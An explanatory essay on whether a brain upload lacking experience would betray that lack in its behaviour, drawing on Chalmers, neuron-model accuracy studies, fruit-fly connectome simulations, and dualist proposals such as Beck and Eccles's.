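# Whether an upload's behaviour would reveal that it lacks consciousness

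## The question and the terms it uses

An upload is a computer system that copies the workings of a particular person's brain closely enough to act as that person would. Nobody has made one of a human being. For now the idea is discussed mostly in the philosophy of mind, as a new form of the old problem of how to tell from the outside whether something has experiences. A successful upload would complain of headaches and praise sunsets just as the original person did, but it might feel and see nothing. Some people think that a lack of experience would show in the upload's behaviour or in the activity of the components that stand in for its neurons. Others think that an upload could have no experience and still do everything the person would have done.

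Much of the difficulty appears in a short online exchange about uploading from 2013, which began with an old joke. Somebody replaces a man's neurons, one at a time, with devices that have exactly the same input-output patterns, and asks him about once a minute whether he still has qualia, the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks. What should the questioner do if the man starts to say "No"? A commenter argued that any supernatural influence on the mind would have to show itself somewhere in the inputs and outputs of neurons. This is plausible because speech is a movement of muscles, and muscles move when nerve cells fire, so whatever alters a person's words must at some point alter the firing of nerve cells.

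Another commenter objected that people who believe in such a supernatural influence would first have to say where it intervenes, while people who don't would have to explain how they had established that the devices were equivalent to the neurons. A single component's input-output behaviour is hard to work out while the component is inside a complex, poorly understood machine, and cutting it out to study it might destroy its ability to respond to the influence.

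These two positions are at least partly compatible, because the argument about speech concerns whether a difference would exist, while the reply mostly concerns whether anybody could find it. The teller of the joke also simply assumes that the devices match the neurons perfectly. In a laboratory, somebody would have to infer the match from measurements, which might have missed something.

### How an upload might come about

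In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) describes three routes to uploading. In one, destructive uploading, technicians freeze a brain and analyse it layer by layer, recording where the neurons and other relevant components lie and how they connect. They then load the record into a computer model that simulates how neurons behave. The original brain does not survive the process.

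In gradual uploading, the route in the joke, tiny devices enter the brain and each attaches to a single neuron. The device learns what the neuron connects to and how to simulate its behaviour. Once the simulation is good enough, the device replaces the neuron. It may leave the cell's receptors in place and send the processing to an outside computer by radio. The devices then move on to other neurons until none of the originals is left.

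Nondestructive uploading leaves the brain intact. The same devices could learn without replacing anything, or a scanner could record the activity of neurons and synapses (the junctions between neurons) from outside the skull. When Chalmers wrote, he did not expect such a scanner soon.

The routes to uploading give an investigator different things to examine. Destructive uploading leaves no original to compare with the copy. Gradual uploading allows someone to question the subject during the process, and nondestructive uploading allows a side-by-side comparison of brain and copy, although the two will diverge as soon as they receive different inputs. Chalmers also separates whether an upload would be conscious, which is the only question considered here, from whether it would be the same person as the original. A molecule-for-molecule twin of somebody would presumably be conscious but would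 still be a different person.

Chalmers asks his readers to suppose a perfect copy of a brain, in which a computational element duplicates the input-output behaviour of each neuron, and further elements do the same for any parts that matter but are smaller than neurons or are not neurons at all. When light reaches the copy's artificial eyes, activity passes through counterparts of the optic nerve, the visual cortex and later areas, and ends in an action like the one the original brain would have produced. Such a system is a functional isomorph of the brain, meaning that its parts stand in the same causal relations as the parts of the original, whatever they are made of. Whether two systems are isomorphs depends on how finely they are divided into parts, because they can match region by region but differ neuron by neuron. Chalmers grants that a computer could not run a functional isomorph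 if some element of the brain worked in a way that no computation can reproduce, but he assumes for the sake of argument that no element does.

### Experience and its absence

In this report, a system is conscious, or has experience, if there is something it is like to be that system. There is something it is like to see red or to have a toothache, and presumably nothing it is like to be a brick. Qualia are the particular qualities of experiences, by which people sort them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zombies* entry gives the smell of roasting coffee as an example. Someone can use the word "qualia" and still hold that qualia are physical features of the brain.

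A zombie, in the loose sense, is a being that behaves like a conscious person but has no experience. Philosophers usually use the term more strictly, for a being that is also physically identical to a conscious person. An upload made of silicon is not physically identical to anyone, so even if it had no experience, it would not be a zombie in the strict sense. Such an upload would not refute the view that the mind is physical, either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many people who hold that view accept that a mere behavioural or functional duplicate of a person might lack qualia.

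One can doubt that uploads are conscious without believing in anything supernatural. What Chalmers calls biological theorists hold that consciousness is essentially biological and that no computer could have it. Functionalists hold that causal structure is what matters, so a nonbiological system with the right organisation can be conscious. Chalmers leans towards functionalism, mainly because he thinks that denying it implies that experience would fade as a brain was gradually replaced, even though behaviour stayed the same. He concludes that consciousness is an organisational invariant, meaning that two systems with the same functional organisation, at a fine enough grain, have the same experiences. Many properties are not organisational invariants. Wetness is one example, since a simulated rainstorm is not wet. Chalmers thinks consciousness is more like computing, because a simulated computer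 is still a computer.

### The pattern of a neuron, of many neurons and of a person

An input-output pattern is the rule that links what something receives to what it sends out, including the probabilities where chance is involved. For one neuron, the rule would give the probability that it fires in the next instant for each possible history of incoming signals. The commenter who expected a supernatural influence to appear in "neuron input/output patterns" may have meant the pattern of each neuron separately or the pattern of many neurons together. The pattern of many neurons together can change even if each neuron's own pattern stays the same.

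Suppose that two neurons, A and B, each respond to a certain flash of light half the time, and that a third neuron, C, fires only when signals from A and B arrive together. If A and B fire independently, C fires on a quarter of the flashes (½ × ½). If A and B always fire on the same flashes, C fires on half of them. A recording of A alone or B alone would show the same rate of one half in both cases. An engineer could therefore replace A and B with devices that each fire half the time, matching each neuron's separate record, and still change how often C fires. The joint pattern of many neurons includes such coordination. The single patterns and the wiring together fix the joint pattern if the neurons' chance events are independent given their inputs, but not if something coordinates those events by another path.

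The whole person also has an input-output pattern, from what reaches the senses to speech and movement. This pattern can stay the same while everything behind it changes. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Kirk imagined a team of tiny people who invade Gulliver's head and disconnect the nerves into and out of his brain. They monitor the incoming signals and send out signals that make his body behave just as it would have done. Gulliver's input-output pattern stays the same, but no member of the team has to do what any particular neuron did. Chalmers has used a different case, related to one of Ned Block's, in which each tiny person takes over the job of a single neuron and passes signals to colleagues by telephone. This preserves the neurons' input-output patterns as well as the person's. Philosophers disagree about whether such a system would have any experience.

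If a copy matches the joint pattern of all the neurons, along with everything else in the body that acts on them or on the muscles, it will also match the person's pattern of behaviour. But a match in behaviour implies very little about whether the copy matches the neurons.

### Physical and non-physical causes

Physicalism is the view that the physical facts fix everything about the mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it with an image adapted from Saul Kripke, in which God creates a universe to a complete physical specification, down to every particle and physical law. Physicalists think God would not have to do anything more to provide for consciousness, while those who think strict zombies are possible hold that he would.

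Causal closure is the claim that every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause, or has its chances fixed by physical causes. The definition includes chances because some physical events may be partly random, so that no physical cause guarantees their outcome. If a neuron's physical state gave it a 30 per cent chance of firing and a non-physical mind raised that chance to 40 per cent, closure would be false, because something non-physical would have helped to set the chances.

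Interactionist dualism is the view that the mind is not physical and changes what the brain does. Anyone who holds it must reject causal closure. Descartes, its best-known proponent, thought that an immaterial mind interacts with the brain, and that without the mind's contribution a human body might still breathe, digest and even walk, but would not act in a distinctively human way.

Epiphenomenalism holds that experience is non-physical and that the brain causes it, but that it has no physical effects. T. H. Huxley, who held the view in the nineteenth century, called human beings conscious automata. G. F. Stout pointed out in 1931 that, if the view were right, human bodies would have built the same bridges and argued about materialism in the same way had nobody ever experienced anything. He thought that common sense would find this incredible, but the view is consistent with causal closure.

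A trace here means a difference in what neurons or bodies do that would be absent without a non-physical influence. Epiphenomenalists expect experience to leave no trace. Interactionists expect some trace in the brain, but their view does not settle where it would occur, how large it would be or whether an instrument could detect it. Interactionists also need an adjusted definition of a zombie, because if minds affect neurons, a physically identical body without a mind would soon stop behaving like a person. Their zombie resembles a person only to the extent that physical causes produce what happens in the person's body, and it has extra physical causes that produce the effects the mind has in the person. An upload might also contain such substitutes, whether or not its builders knew it.

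### Three claims that are easily run together

The statement that an upload's behaviour would reveal a lack of consciousness can mean that the lack would change what neurons do, or that it would change what the upload says and does. People who make either claim often also assume that no other evidence is available. Each of these three claims could be true while the others are false, with one partial exception discussed below.

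Missing experience can change what neurons, or the devices that replace them, do only if experience affects firing in the original brain. Interactionists attribute that effect to a non-physical mind, and physicalists attribute it to whatever physical process experience consists in. The copy must also lack a substitute with the same effects, since a silicon part could reproduce every effect that experience has on a neuron without having any experience itself. The claim that missing experience would change the firing therefore fails for any copy that is stipulated to match the neurons' joint pattern of firing. It is a real prediction only about copies built from measurements and a theory of how neurons work. The prediction is that such a copy would go wrong somewhere, and that its builders could not fix it without supplying either experience or something that has the same effects.

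A change in speech or conduct requires more than a difference among the neurons. The difference has to reach the muscles, and many differences might cancel out or stay too small to matter on the way. If the upload has the same kind of body as the person, though, any change in its conduct does require a change in some neurons or their replacements, because it cannot speak differently unless the signals to its muscles differ. An upload by definition acts as the person would, so the claim has to be that an attempt to make an upload without experience would fail and produce something that behaved unlike the person. This failure would reveal something about consciousness only if observers had some reason to blame it on missing experience rather than an ordinary mistake in the copying.

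The claim that no evidence other than behaviour is available would be true only if nothing about an upload's material, its internal organisation, or how it came to act as it does gave any reason to think it conscious or unconscious. Biological theorists reject this because they take the material to be decisive, and functionalists reject it too if they look past behaviour to the causal structure inside. Chalmers points out that nobody has a "consciousness meter" that could settle the matter directly, which gives the claim some support. He also cites Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a scientist in a black-and-white room who knows every physical fact about colour but does not know what it is like to see red. If Mary's case is sound, a complete physical description of an upload would leave a question about its experience open. But the description could still make one answer more likely than another,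 and the claim would then be false.

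## Whether a neuron's inputs and outputs can be copied and checked

The teller of the joke about gradual replacement can stipulate that the devices have exactly the right input-output patterns, but an engineer would have to discover those patterns by measurement. How hard that would be depends on what counts as an input or an output.

### What a neuron receives and sends

In the textbook account, a neuron receives signals at its synapses, most of which lie on branching fibres called dendrites. At each synapse, another cell releases a chemical called a neurotransmitter, which raises or lowers the voltage across the neuron's membrane. If the voltage passes a threshold, the neuron sends a pulse lasting about a millisecond, called a spike, down its output fibre. The spike makes the neuron release neurotransmitter onto other cells. If this account were complete, a copy would only have to send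 the right spikes in response to the spikes it received.

Neurons do much more than this. Some never spike and instead release transmitter in amounts that vary continuously with their voltage. Gap junctions, which are pores between neighbouring cells, let current pass without any transmitter. Neuromodulators such as dopamine, and the small protein-like molecules called neuropeptides, can spread beyond a single synapse and change how cells respond for seconds or much longer. Nitric oxide, a gas, passes through membranes, so it can reach cells that share no synapse with the cell that made it. The combined currents of many neurons create electric fields that slightly shift the voltage of nearby cells. A neuron's synapses also strengthen or weaken with use, and it grows and loses connections and switches genes on and off, so it may respond differently to the same signal a week later.

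Matching a neuron's input-output pattern can be a modest task or an enormous one, depending on which inputs and outputs count and over what period. A device might match a neuron's spikes when current enters at the cell body but fail when signals arrive on the dendrites, where their position and timing matter. A device that handled dendritic signals correctly for a second might learn nothing over a month. One that learned properly might still release no nitric oxide, and the cells around it could then slowly change their behaviour even though all the device's own spikes were correct.

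Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, uses behaviour to decide how much detail a copy needs. To specify a functional organisation, one lists its components, the possible states of each, and the rules by which each state depends on earlier states and on inputs. The components must be fine-grained enough to determine how the whole system is disposed to behave. He thinks neurons are probably fine-grained enough, and adds that if glia (non-neuronal cells in the brain) play a real role, they count as components and need replacing too. His imagined chip has tiny transducers that convert electrical signals and ions into digital signals and back. Once chips have replaced two neighbouring neurons, a digital link can replace the chemistry between them. The same would presumably apply to nitric oxide, which a chip would need to release only while living cells nearby still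 responded to it.

*Everything and More*, a philosophical paper on the prospects of brain emulation, explains how the practical difficulty depends on how much detail must be copied. If a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which, were enough, the engineering would be extremely hard but the goal would be clear. If neurochemical details also matter, the route is much less clear, and copying every molecule would require far too much information to be feasible soon.

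Even a simplified version of a neuron's input-output pattern is too large to test exhaustively. A neuron with only a hundred inputs, each either active or silent in each of ten successive milliseconds, has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible input histories, or about 10³⁰¹, and a real cortical neuron has thousands of synapses. Because firing is partly random, each history would also have to be tested many times. Suppose a device fires 30 per cent of the time in a situation where the cell fires 40 per cent of the time. An experimenter would need about 170 trials to detect the difference by ordinary statistical standards (a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of catching a real difference). If the cell fires 31 per cent of the time, the number rises to about 16,600, and the cell would have to stay in the same condition throughout. Anyone who claims a match therefore relies on a model to generalise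 from a small sample of tests to the untested cases.

### How well models match single neurons

*How Good Are Neuron Models?* (Gerstner and Naud, 2009) reviews contests in which modellers tried to predict the spikes of real neurons. Experimenters injected a fluctuating current into a cell and gave the contestants part of the recording. The contestants then had to predict when the cell would fire during the rest. Quite simple models, with a firing threshold that rises after each spike, did better than more detailed models of the membrane. The organisers judged the scores against how well the neuron reproduced its own spikes when it received the same current again. This is the right comparison, because variation in the neuron's own responses limits how well any model can predict them.

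Abu-Hassan, Taylor and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal solid state neurons*, went further and designed electronic circuits to behave like particular cells. They injected complicated currents into two rat neurons, one from the hippocampus and one from the part of the brain stem that controls breathing, and recorded each cell's voltage. They used a little under a second of each recording to estimate the properties of the cell's ion channels, the pores that carry current through the membrane. They then solved the circuit's equations in software to predict the cell's voltage under other currents. Across 60 patterns of current, predicted and measured voltages agreed to between 94 and 97 per cent.

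That figure measures the average distance between two voltage traces, and a neuron spends very little of its time spiking, so a model can score highly even if it mistimes the spikes. Suppose a neuron fires only two spikes in a second, each a millisecond wide, and the model mistimes both but otherwise matches the trace exactly. The traces then differ for four milliseconds in a thousand. If the difference is the full height of a spike, the formula that Abu-Hassan and colleagues used gives an agreement of about 94 per cent. They also scored how well the spikes themselves coincided, and in the examples they give, the scores were 29 and 43 per cent for the hippocampal cell and 71 and 56 per cent for the respiratory one. Some of the shortfall may come from the cell itself, because small fluctuations in its voltage shift its spikes from one trial to the next.

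The experiment also left out most of what a neuron normally receives. The current entered at the cell body, and the model treated the dendrites as passive cables. In a living brain, signals arrive mostly on the dendrites, which can produce their own spikes, and Abu-Hassan and colleagues accept that a fuller model would need a second compartment for them. The respiratory neuron was also in a slice of brain stem, which raises the objection from the 2013 exchange that removing a component from the brain to study it may destroy its ability to respond to the disputed influence. Even a perfect match in a slice would be weak evidence about neurons in an awake brain.

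Dendrites complicate the rule relating a single neuron's inputs to its output. According to the review *Dendrites and Efficiency*, Poirazi and Mel showed in 2003 that predicting a pyramidal neuron's output took an artificial network of at least two layers, one for the dendrites and one for the threshold at the cell body. More recent experiments found that some dendrites can compute "exclusive or", responding to either of two signals but not to both together. In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) trained networks on a harder target, a cortical pyramidal cell's response to rich patterns of synaptic input in space and time, and needed seven layers. *In the Spotlight*, a note from their research centre, ELSC, on the version published in 2021, says that matching one cortical neuron takes roughly 600 to 900 simple artificial neurons.

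In that study, however, Beniaguev and colleagues trained the network to imitate a more detailed computer model of a neuron, not a living cell, so it could not learn anything the model omitted. Their result is good evidence that a computable rule of manageable size can describe the known electrical behaviour of a cortical neuron, but it gives no evidence about whether living neurons do anything else.

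### Whole brains, so far those of flies

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, modelled the brain of an adult fruit fly with 127,400 neurons, wired according to a connectome with about 50 million synaptic connections. Every neuron follows the same rule. Its voltage rests at −52 millivolts, and each incoming spike raises or lowers it in proportion to the number of synapses. This effect fades within milliseconds. If the voltage reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and resets. The modellers left only one parameter free, the strength of a single synapse, and took the others from earlier work.

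Shiu and colleagues then compared the model's predictions with living flies. In one screen, they used light to activate 106 types of neuron, one type at a time, and watched whether the fly extended part of its proboscis. The model predicted that 11 types would cause this movement, and 10 did. Of the 95 it predicted would not, 4 did. Over 164 predictions of various kinds, 91 per cent agreed with experiment. This total slightly overstates the model's accuracy, because most cell types in the screen do not move the proboscis, and answering "no movement" every time would have been right for 92 of the 106. Without the screen, the figure is 84 per cent, which is still impressive for a model with one free parameter. When the researchers shuffled the connection strengths at random, sugar-sensing neurons activated a motor neuron for feeding in only 1 of 100 simulations, compared with all of them with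 the real strengths.

These predictions mostly concern whether a cell responds or a movement happens. They don't cover spike timing, and Shiu and colleagues did not expect the absolute firing rates to be accurate. Their model leaves out the shapes of neurons, gap junctions, non-spiking cells, long-range neuropeptides and the animal's internal state. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) calls it a genuine whole-brain spiking model, though with highly simplified neurons.

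The same approach now extends to the nerve cord, the fly's rough equivalent of a spinal cord. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, ran a network of 172,433 neurons with the 2024 model's settings unchanged. They chose 15 pathways whose function in living flies was already known and set the criteria for success in advance. Seven pathways passed, four failed, and four worked only under special conditions or in a way the model could not fully capture.

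The researchers also connected the network to a simulated body, using two fixed rules to translate between the body and the neurons. The simulated flies reached 95 per cent of the odour sources in a set of arenas. When the researchers shuffled the wiring but kept each neuron's number of connections the same, the flies reached 18 per cent. But extra activity on one side of the leg circuits turned the simulated fly away from that side, whereas a living fly would turn towards it. So a copy can perform well at a task while some of its parts do the wrong thing, and someone who only watched the fly find odour sources would have missed the error.

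*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes a simulation, which matches a system's outputs, perhaps by other means, from an emulation, which matches them by reproducing the same internal causes at some chosen level of detail. Its minimum requirements for an emulation include a verified connectome, diverse cell types, neurons divided into compartments, interacting neuromodulators, and connections that grow and disappear. Neither fly model comes close to meeting these requirements, and as of 2025 the report found no model of any animal that scored highly on every dimension it rated.

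Checking a copy may be as hard as building one. Zanichelli and colleagues report that nobody has recorded individual spikes from more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. The nearest attempts cover about 80 per cent of a larval zebrafish's brain and about half the neurons of the worm *C. elegans*, typically too slowly to catch individual spikes and only for minutes or hours. Sensors exist for only a small fraction of the hundreds of modulatory chemicals. Recordings of an undisturbed brain are often not enough to determine a model's settings, so experimenters also have to stimulate or silence particular cells and see what changes. Zanichelli and colleagues think only experiments can settle which biological details a faithful copy needs. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, an article about their report, puts human brain emulation a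 few decades away.

### Whether only a neuron could do everything a neuron does

Besides the missing data, some philosophers see a problem with the material a copy would be made of. Rosa Cao argues in *Multiple Realizability and the Spirit of Functionalism* (2022) that functionalists have been too quick to assume that very different materials could do a neuron's job. What a thing has to do limits what it can be made of. If a neuron only had to add up signals and fire, many materials would serve. But neuroscientists have steadily found more that neurons do, and each addition narrows the options. Perhaps only something much like a neuron could do all of it. Cao's argument applies the functionalist's own standard strictly, without appealing to any special power in living matter.

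Peter Godfrey-Smith reaches a similar view from cell biology. In *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism* (2016), he stresses that what cells do depends on events at a very small scale, where molecules jostle at random in water and the cell continually rebuilds itself. He doubts that a system without such processes would share a brain's functional organisation in the relevant detail.

Functionalists can reply that not everything a neuron does is part of its functional role. For example, few people would require a replacement chip to weigh the same as the neuron. One way to decide which features count is Chalmers's test of whether a feature affects how the whole system is disposed to behave, although this may include a great deal of chemistry. The argument is also stronger against a single chip in a living brain than against a complete upload, because the chip has to exchange real molecules with real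 cells, while a program could calculate the spread of nitric oxide and how its simulated neurons respond.

Chalmers also replies that the copy need not be exact. He wrote in *The Conscious Mind* (1996) that, for duplicating our cognitive capacities, "a close approximation is as good as the real thing". Brains are noisy, so the same operation can produce any result within a range. The copy's result may differ from the brain's on a given occasion, but if it falls within that range, the brain could just as well have produced it.

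A copy has to match the probabilities of a neuron's responses, including any coordination between neurons, as well as keep each response within the band. If a neuron fires on half of all flashes, then firing and not firing are both within the band. A copy that fired on every flash would therefore pass any single check, but after a hundred flashes it would clearly be wrong, since the neuron's chance of firing on all of them is about 1 in 10³⁰.

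A reader's comment on the online announcement of Mogensen's *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (2024) quotes Godfrey-Smith's answer from a footnote to a 2023 paper. He agrees that noise matters, but counts it as one more functional feature of living systems. He adds that neurons change through normal operation, so they never respond to the same stimulus twice in the same way. The rules relating their inputs to their outputs keep changing and the effects compound, which a comparison of single operations misses. He concludes that living and artificial systems differ in function, and that calling them roughly identical hides the difference.

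He is right that single operations are the wrong test. But a neuron whose responses change with use still follows a rule, provided that the rule takes its whole history into account, and a copy could follow such a rule too. Divergence over time is not an objection by itself either, since the same brain, started twice from the same state, would also diverge if its random noise differed. The test is whether the copy's history is one that the person could have had. A slight error in how synapses strengthen might be undetectable for a day but, after ten years, produce somebody the original could never have become. Nobody knows how small the error would have to be to avoid this. If Cao and Godfrey-Smith are right, many attempted uploads will fail to act as the person would, but the cause will be missing chemistry, and they would fail in the same way whether or not they had experiences.

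### Fields and physics that a copy might omit

A copy that reproduced every synapse could still leave out ephaptic coupling, in which neurons affect one another through electric fields rather than synapses. In *Ephaptic Coupling of Cortical Neurons* (2011), Costas Anastassiou and colleagues applied weak fields to slices of rat cortex and recorded from the cells. The fields changed the voltage at the cell body by less than half a millivolt, but those that fluctuated fewer than about eight times a second could still strongly influence when the cells fired. Such a field could make two neurons fire together without changing either one's average rate, so copies that treated each neuron separately might get the joint pattern wrong.

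Johnjoe McFadden, a molecular geneticist, holds that conscious experience is the brain's electromagnetic field, and that the field affects behaviour by triggering neurons that are already close to firing. On his theory, a copy made of chips that were unaffected by one another's fields would lack the human kind of consciousness, and it should also behave differently from the original, because no field would be influencing its firing. But the field's influence is ordinary physics, so an engineer could calculate it and add its effect to each simulated neuron. The upload would then behave like the original without such a field, and on McFadden's theory it would still lack our kind of experience. The work on ephaptic coupling supports his claim that fields affect firing, but it gives no particular reason to think that the field is conscious experience.

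The physicist Roger Penrose thinks that the brain uses a physical process that no computer can simulate. His argument, in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and later books, starts from Gödel's theorem that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic leaves some true statement unproved. Human mathematicians, he says, can see that the statement is true, so their understanding cannot consist in running any such system. He suggests that the non-computable process involves the collapse of quantum states, and he and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff have proposed that it takes place in microtubules, tiny tubes inside cells. If he is right, an upload on an ordinary computer would sooner or later fail at something the person could do.

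Most critics attack the second step. A mathematician can see that the unproved statement is true only if they know the system is consistent, and nobody seems able to know that about a system complex enough to describe their own reasoning. Max Tegmark raised a physical objection in 2000, calculating that quantum states in microtubules would last about a ten-trillionth of a second, far too short a time to affect a neuron's firing, although Hameroff and others dispute his assumptions. Chalmers sees little evidence that neurons do anything uncomputable. He adds that if they did, his principle of organisational invariance would still hold, because a silicon system that could not do what neurons do would not be a functional isomorph.

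An upload's failures could not establish Penrose's view by themselves. Any finite record of inputs and outputs can be reproduced by some program, even if only by one that stores the record as a table. A mistake would prove that this program was wrong, but someone would still have to show that no better one was possible.

### What a mismatch would show

Researchers have had some practice in diagnosing mismatches between fly models and living flies. In a living fly, a neuron called the giant fibre triggers a muscle for jumping, but it did not do so in the network that Minnick and colleagues built. The connectome showed only 13 chemical synapses between the giant fibre and the muscle's motor neuron, but biologists already knew that gap junctions also join the two cells. When the researchers added a connection by hand to stand for the gap junctions, the signal got through. Another mismatch arose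 because software that guesses each neuron's transmitter from images had classed an important inhibitory cell as excitatory. Shiu and colleagues suspected that one of their model's failures involved a cell that uses neuropeptides, so they disabled a gene needed to process neuropeptides in that cell in living flies. This had the same effect as silencing the cell, which supported their suspicion.

Each of these explanations had some support apart from the mismatch it was meant to explain. Without such support, adjusting the model to remove a mismatch proves little, because a modeller with enough adjustable numbers can remove almost any mismatch. This matters for the argument that a supernatural influence would have to show up in the behaviour of neurons. In the earlier example, a non-physical mind raises a neuron's chance of firing from 30 to 40 per cent. A network trained on recordings of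 that neuron would reproduce the 40 per cent, so the influence would go unnoticed. Only a model built from the cell's physical parts, and not adjusted to fit its firing, would give 30 per cent and reveal the difference.

No existing model of that kind is accurate enough to make a gap of ten percentage points surprising. Before treating such a gap as more than a sign of an incomplete model, an investigator would have to rule out noise, errors in the wiring, missing chemicals, fields and unfamiliar physics, and then find the same gap in other cells and other laboratories. The evidence would be stronger if the gap appeared only in conscious subjects and vanished under anaesthesia, but anaesthetics also act directly on ion channels and synapses, so the investigator would have to rule out those effects too.

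## Non-physical influences that would change what neurons do

If interactionist dualists are right, even a perfect physical model of a brain, with no errors in the wiring and no missing chemicals, would get some of the neurons' firing wrong.

### The argument for a trace

Suppose a woman decides to raise her arm, and her decision is an event in a non-physical mind. Her arm rises because signals from her brain make motor neurons fire, which makes muscle fibres contract. If earlier physical events fixed the chances of everything in this chain, the arm would have been just as likely to rise without the decision. So if the decision made a difference, at least one event in the chain must have been more or less likely than physics alone would have made it. Elitzur, a physicist who calls himself a reluctant dualist, reaches the same conclusion in *Consciousness Makes a Difference* about someone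 who picks a rose partly because of how red it looks. He bases his dualism on people's bafflement about qualia.

A non-physical mind would leave no trace in the brain if it only ever caused what would have happened anyway. But then a woman who raised her arm could not truthfully say that it would have stayed down if she had not decided to raise it. One could also suppose an influence that keeps all the statistics of neural firing unchanged.

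The departure from physics may occur in only one place. If the mind makes one cell in the motor cortex fire when it otherwise would not have, every later cell responds normally to an abnormal signal, and an investigator who tested only the later cells would find nothing wrong. The mind might instead act on a glial cell or an electric field, although some neurons must eventually fire differently if the arm is to move. The argument therefore shows that an effective influence leaves a trace somewhere, but not where it would be or how large.

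### Copies built from laws and copies built from recordings

An engineer could copy a woman's brain by mapping its cells, channels and chemicals and then calculating from physical law what they will do. This calculation would leave out any influence from a non-physical mind. If such a mind changed what her neurons do, the upload should behave differently from her, perhaps by leaving its arm at its side when she would have raised hers.

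Another engineer might record neurons for months, without asking why they fire, and build components that respond as the recorded cells did. Like the network trained on one neuron's recordings in the earlier example, this copy would include any regular effect of the mind, even one that depended on circumstances. If the mind always acted in the same way when the brain was in the same state, enough recordings would reveal the rule, however complicated it was.

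An influence that responded afresh to each situation would be harder to copy. Suppose the mind weighs reasons and makes choices that the state of the brain does not determine. The mind might then act differently on two occasions when the brain was in exactly the same state, and a record of its earlier choices would not show what it would choose next.

Suppose 10,000 neurons each have a 30 per cent chance of firing at a certain moment. On half of all occasions the woman decides to move, and her mind raises each neuron's chance to 40 per cent. A component built from the record of any one neuron would have a 35 per cent chance of firing on every occasion. In the woman's brain, about 4,000 neurons fire when she decides to move and about 3,000 when she doesn't. In the copy, about 3,500 components fire every time, and the number would rarely fall below 3,400 or rise above 3,600. If the movement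 requires 3,800 to fire, the copy practically never moves, whereas the woman moves on half the occasions.

An engineer who recorded all the cells together would notice that the totals fell into two groups, and could add a simulated coin toss that raised all the chances at once. The upload would then move as often as the woman, but at moments unrelated to her reasons. If her reasons showed up beforehand in the activity of other neurons, though, a better model could use that activity to get the timing right. An influence can be missing from every recording only if it depends on something with no regular counterpart in the brain. That is a strong claim, because people's choices depend heavily on what they have seen, what they remember and how much alcohol they have drunk, all of which affect the brain.

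Even a copy that lacked the influence might be hard to detect. Nobody knows what the woman would have chosen on a given occasion, so a single odd choice proves little. Over months, her friends might notice that the upload's choices had become erratic or out of character, but an ordinary copying error could have the same effect.

The influence might also act on the replacement parts, and the upload could then acquire a mind of the same kind. But an influence that works by changing the odds of chance events in living cells would have little opportunity to act on conventional digital hardware. Chip designers make sure that small disturbances do not change stored digits, and programs that need random numbers usually calculate them from a starting number, so the same start always gives the same result. Engineers could add truly random components, but interactionists would still have to explain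 why a mind would act on them.

### Whether isolating a neuron would hide the influence

An interactionist has reason to share the worry in the 2013 exchange about cutting out a component to study it, because a mind that acts on an awake brain may have no effect on a slice in a dish. A device modelled on the isolated cell's behaviour would then not reproduce the mind's effects, and neither would a device designed from physical law.

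But the influence could still be detected. If isolation removes it, the same neuron should behave differently in a slice and in an awake brain, even when it receives the same physical inputs in both. The device fitted in the slice should also fail when someone puts it into the brain. An interactionist who raises the objection has to accept both predictions.

Recording the neuron in place avoids isolating it. Experimenters already do this with single neurons in awake animals, and sometimes in patients having brain surgery. But an electrode in one cell does not register the input at each of the cell's thousands of synapses, or the neuromodulators and fields around it. If the cell fires more often than its known inputs predict, the extra firing might come from a mind or from an unmeasured physical input.

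A better experiment would measure every input to a neuron while it is still in the brain, isolate the cell, deliver the same inputs again, and compare its responses. The cell would have to be in the same condition both times, which is difficult because a slice differs from a living brain in its chemistry and background activity. Nobody can yet measure all the inputs, and an unexplained difference might still come from an unknown one. The isolation objection gives good reason to distrust the match between a device and a neuron in a slice, but it does not weaken the argument for a trace.

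### Beck and Eccles on the release of transmitter

John Eccles, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on how nerve cells excite and inhibit one another, was a convinced dualist. He and the physicist Friedrich Beck proposed a specific place where the mind could act. *Quantum aspects of brain activity and the role of consciousness* (Beck and Eccles, 1992) begins with the ending of a nerve fibre, where small sacs called vesicles hold transmitter. When an impulse arrives, a vesicle may fuse with the membrane and release its transmitter into the synapse, a process called exocytosis. The probability that an impulse causes a release is well below 1.

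Beck and Eccles treat the trigger for transmitter release as a quantum event. In their model, a particle has to get past a barrier that it lacks the energy to climb, which quantum mechanics permits with a certain probability and physicists call tunnelling. They propose that a conscious intention briefly raises the probability of release at many synapses in selected parts of the cortex. More transmitter then reaches the receiving cells, more of those cells fire, and the intended movement follows. The mind only makes existing impulses more effective, so it does not have to start any itself.

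Quantum mechanics leaves each single release of transmitter undetermined, but it does determine the probability of release. A mind that raised this probability, as Beck and Eccles propose, would be changing something that physics had already fixed. Mohrhoff (1997), in *Interactionism, energy conservation, and the violation of physical laws*, argues that interactionism implies departures from physical law even if it appeals to quantum indeterminism. Beck and Eccles's proposal therefore predicts that synapses release transmitter more often during intentions than expected from their physical state.

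Elitzur raises a further difficulty for such proposals. If the mind's effect on the releases were random, it could not help anyone pick a red rose rather than a white one. If the effect is systematic, it imposes order on a disordered process, which the second law of thermodynamics does not allow without the use of energy. He compares this to Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that sorts fast molecules from slow ones and so gets useful work out of heat without using energy. However, the minimum energy needed is only about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules for each yes-or-no choice at body temperature, while a brain uses about 20 joules a second. The objection is about consistency with physical law and does not provide a practical measurement. Elitzur accepts that his own dualism may require the conservation laws to be wrong.

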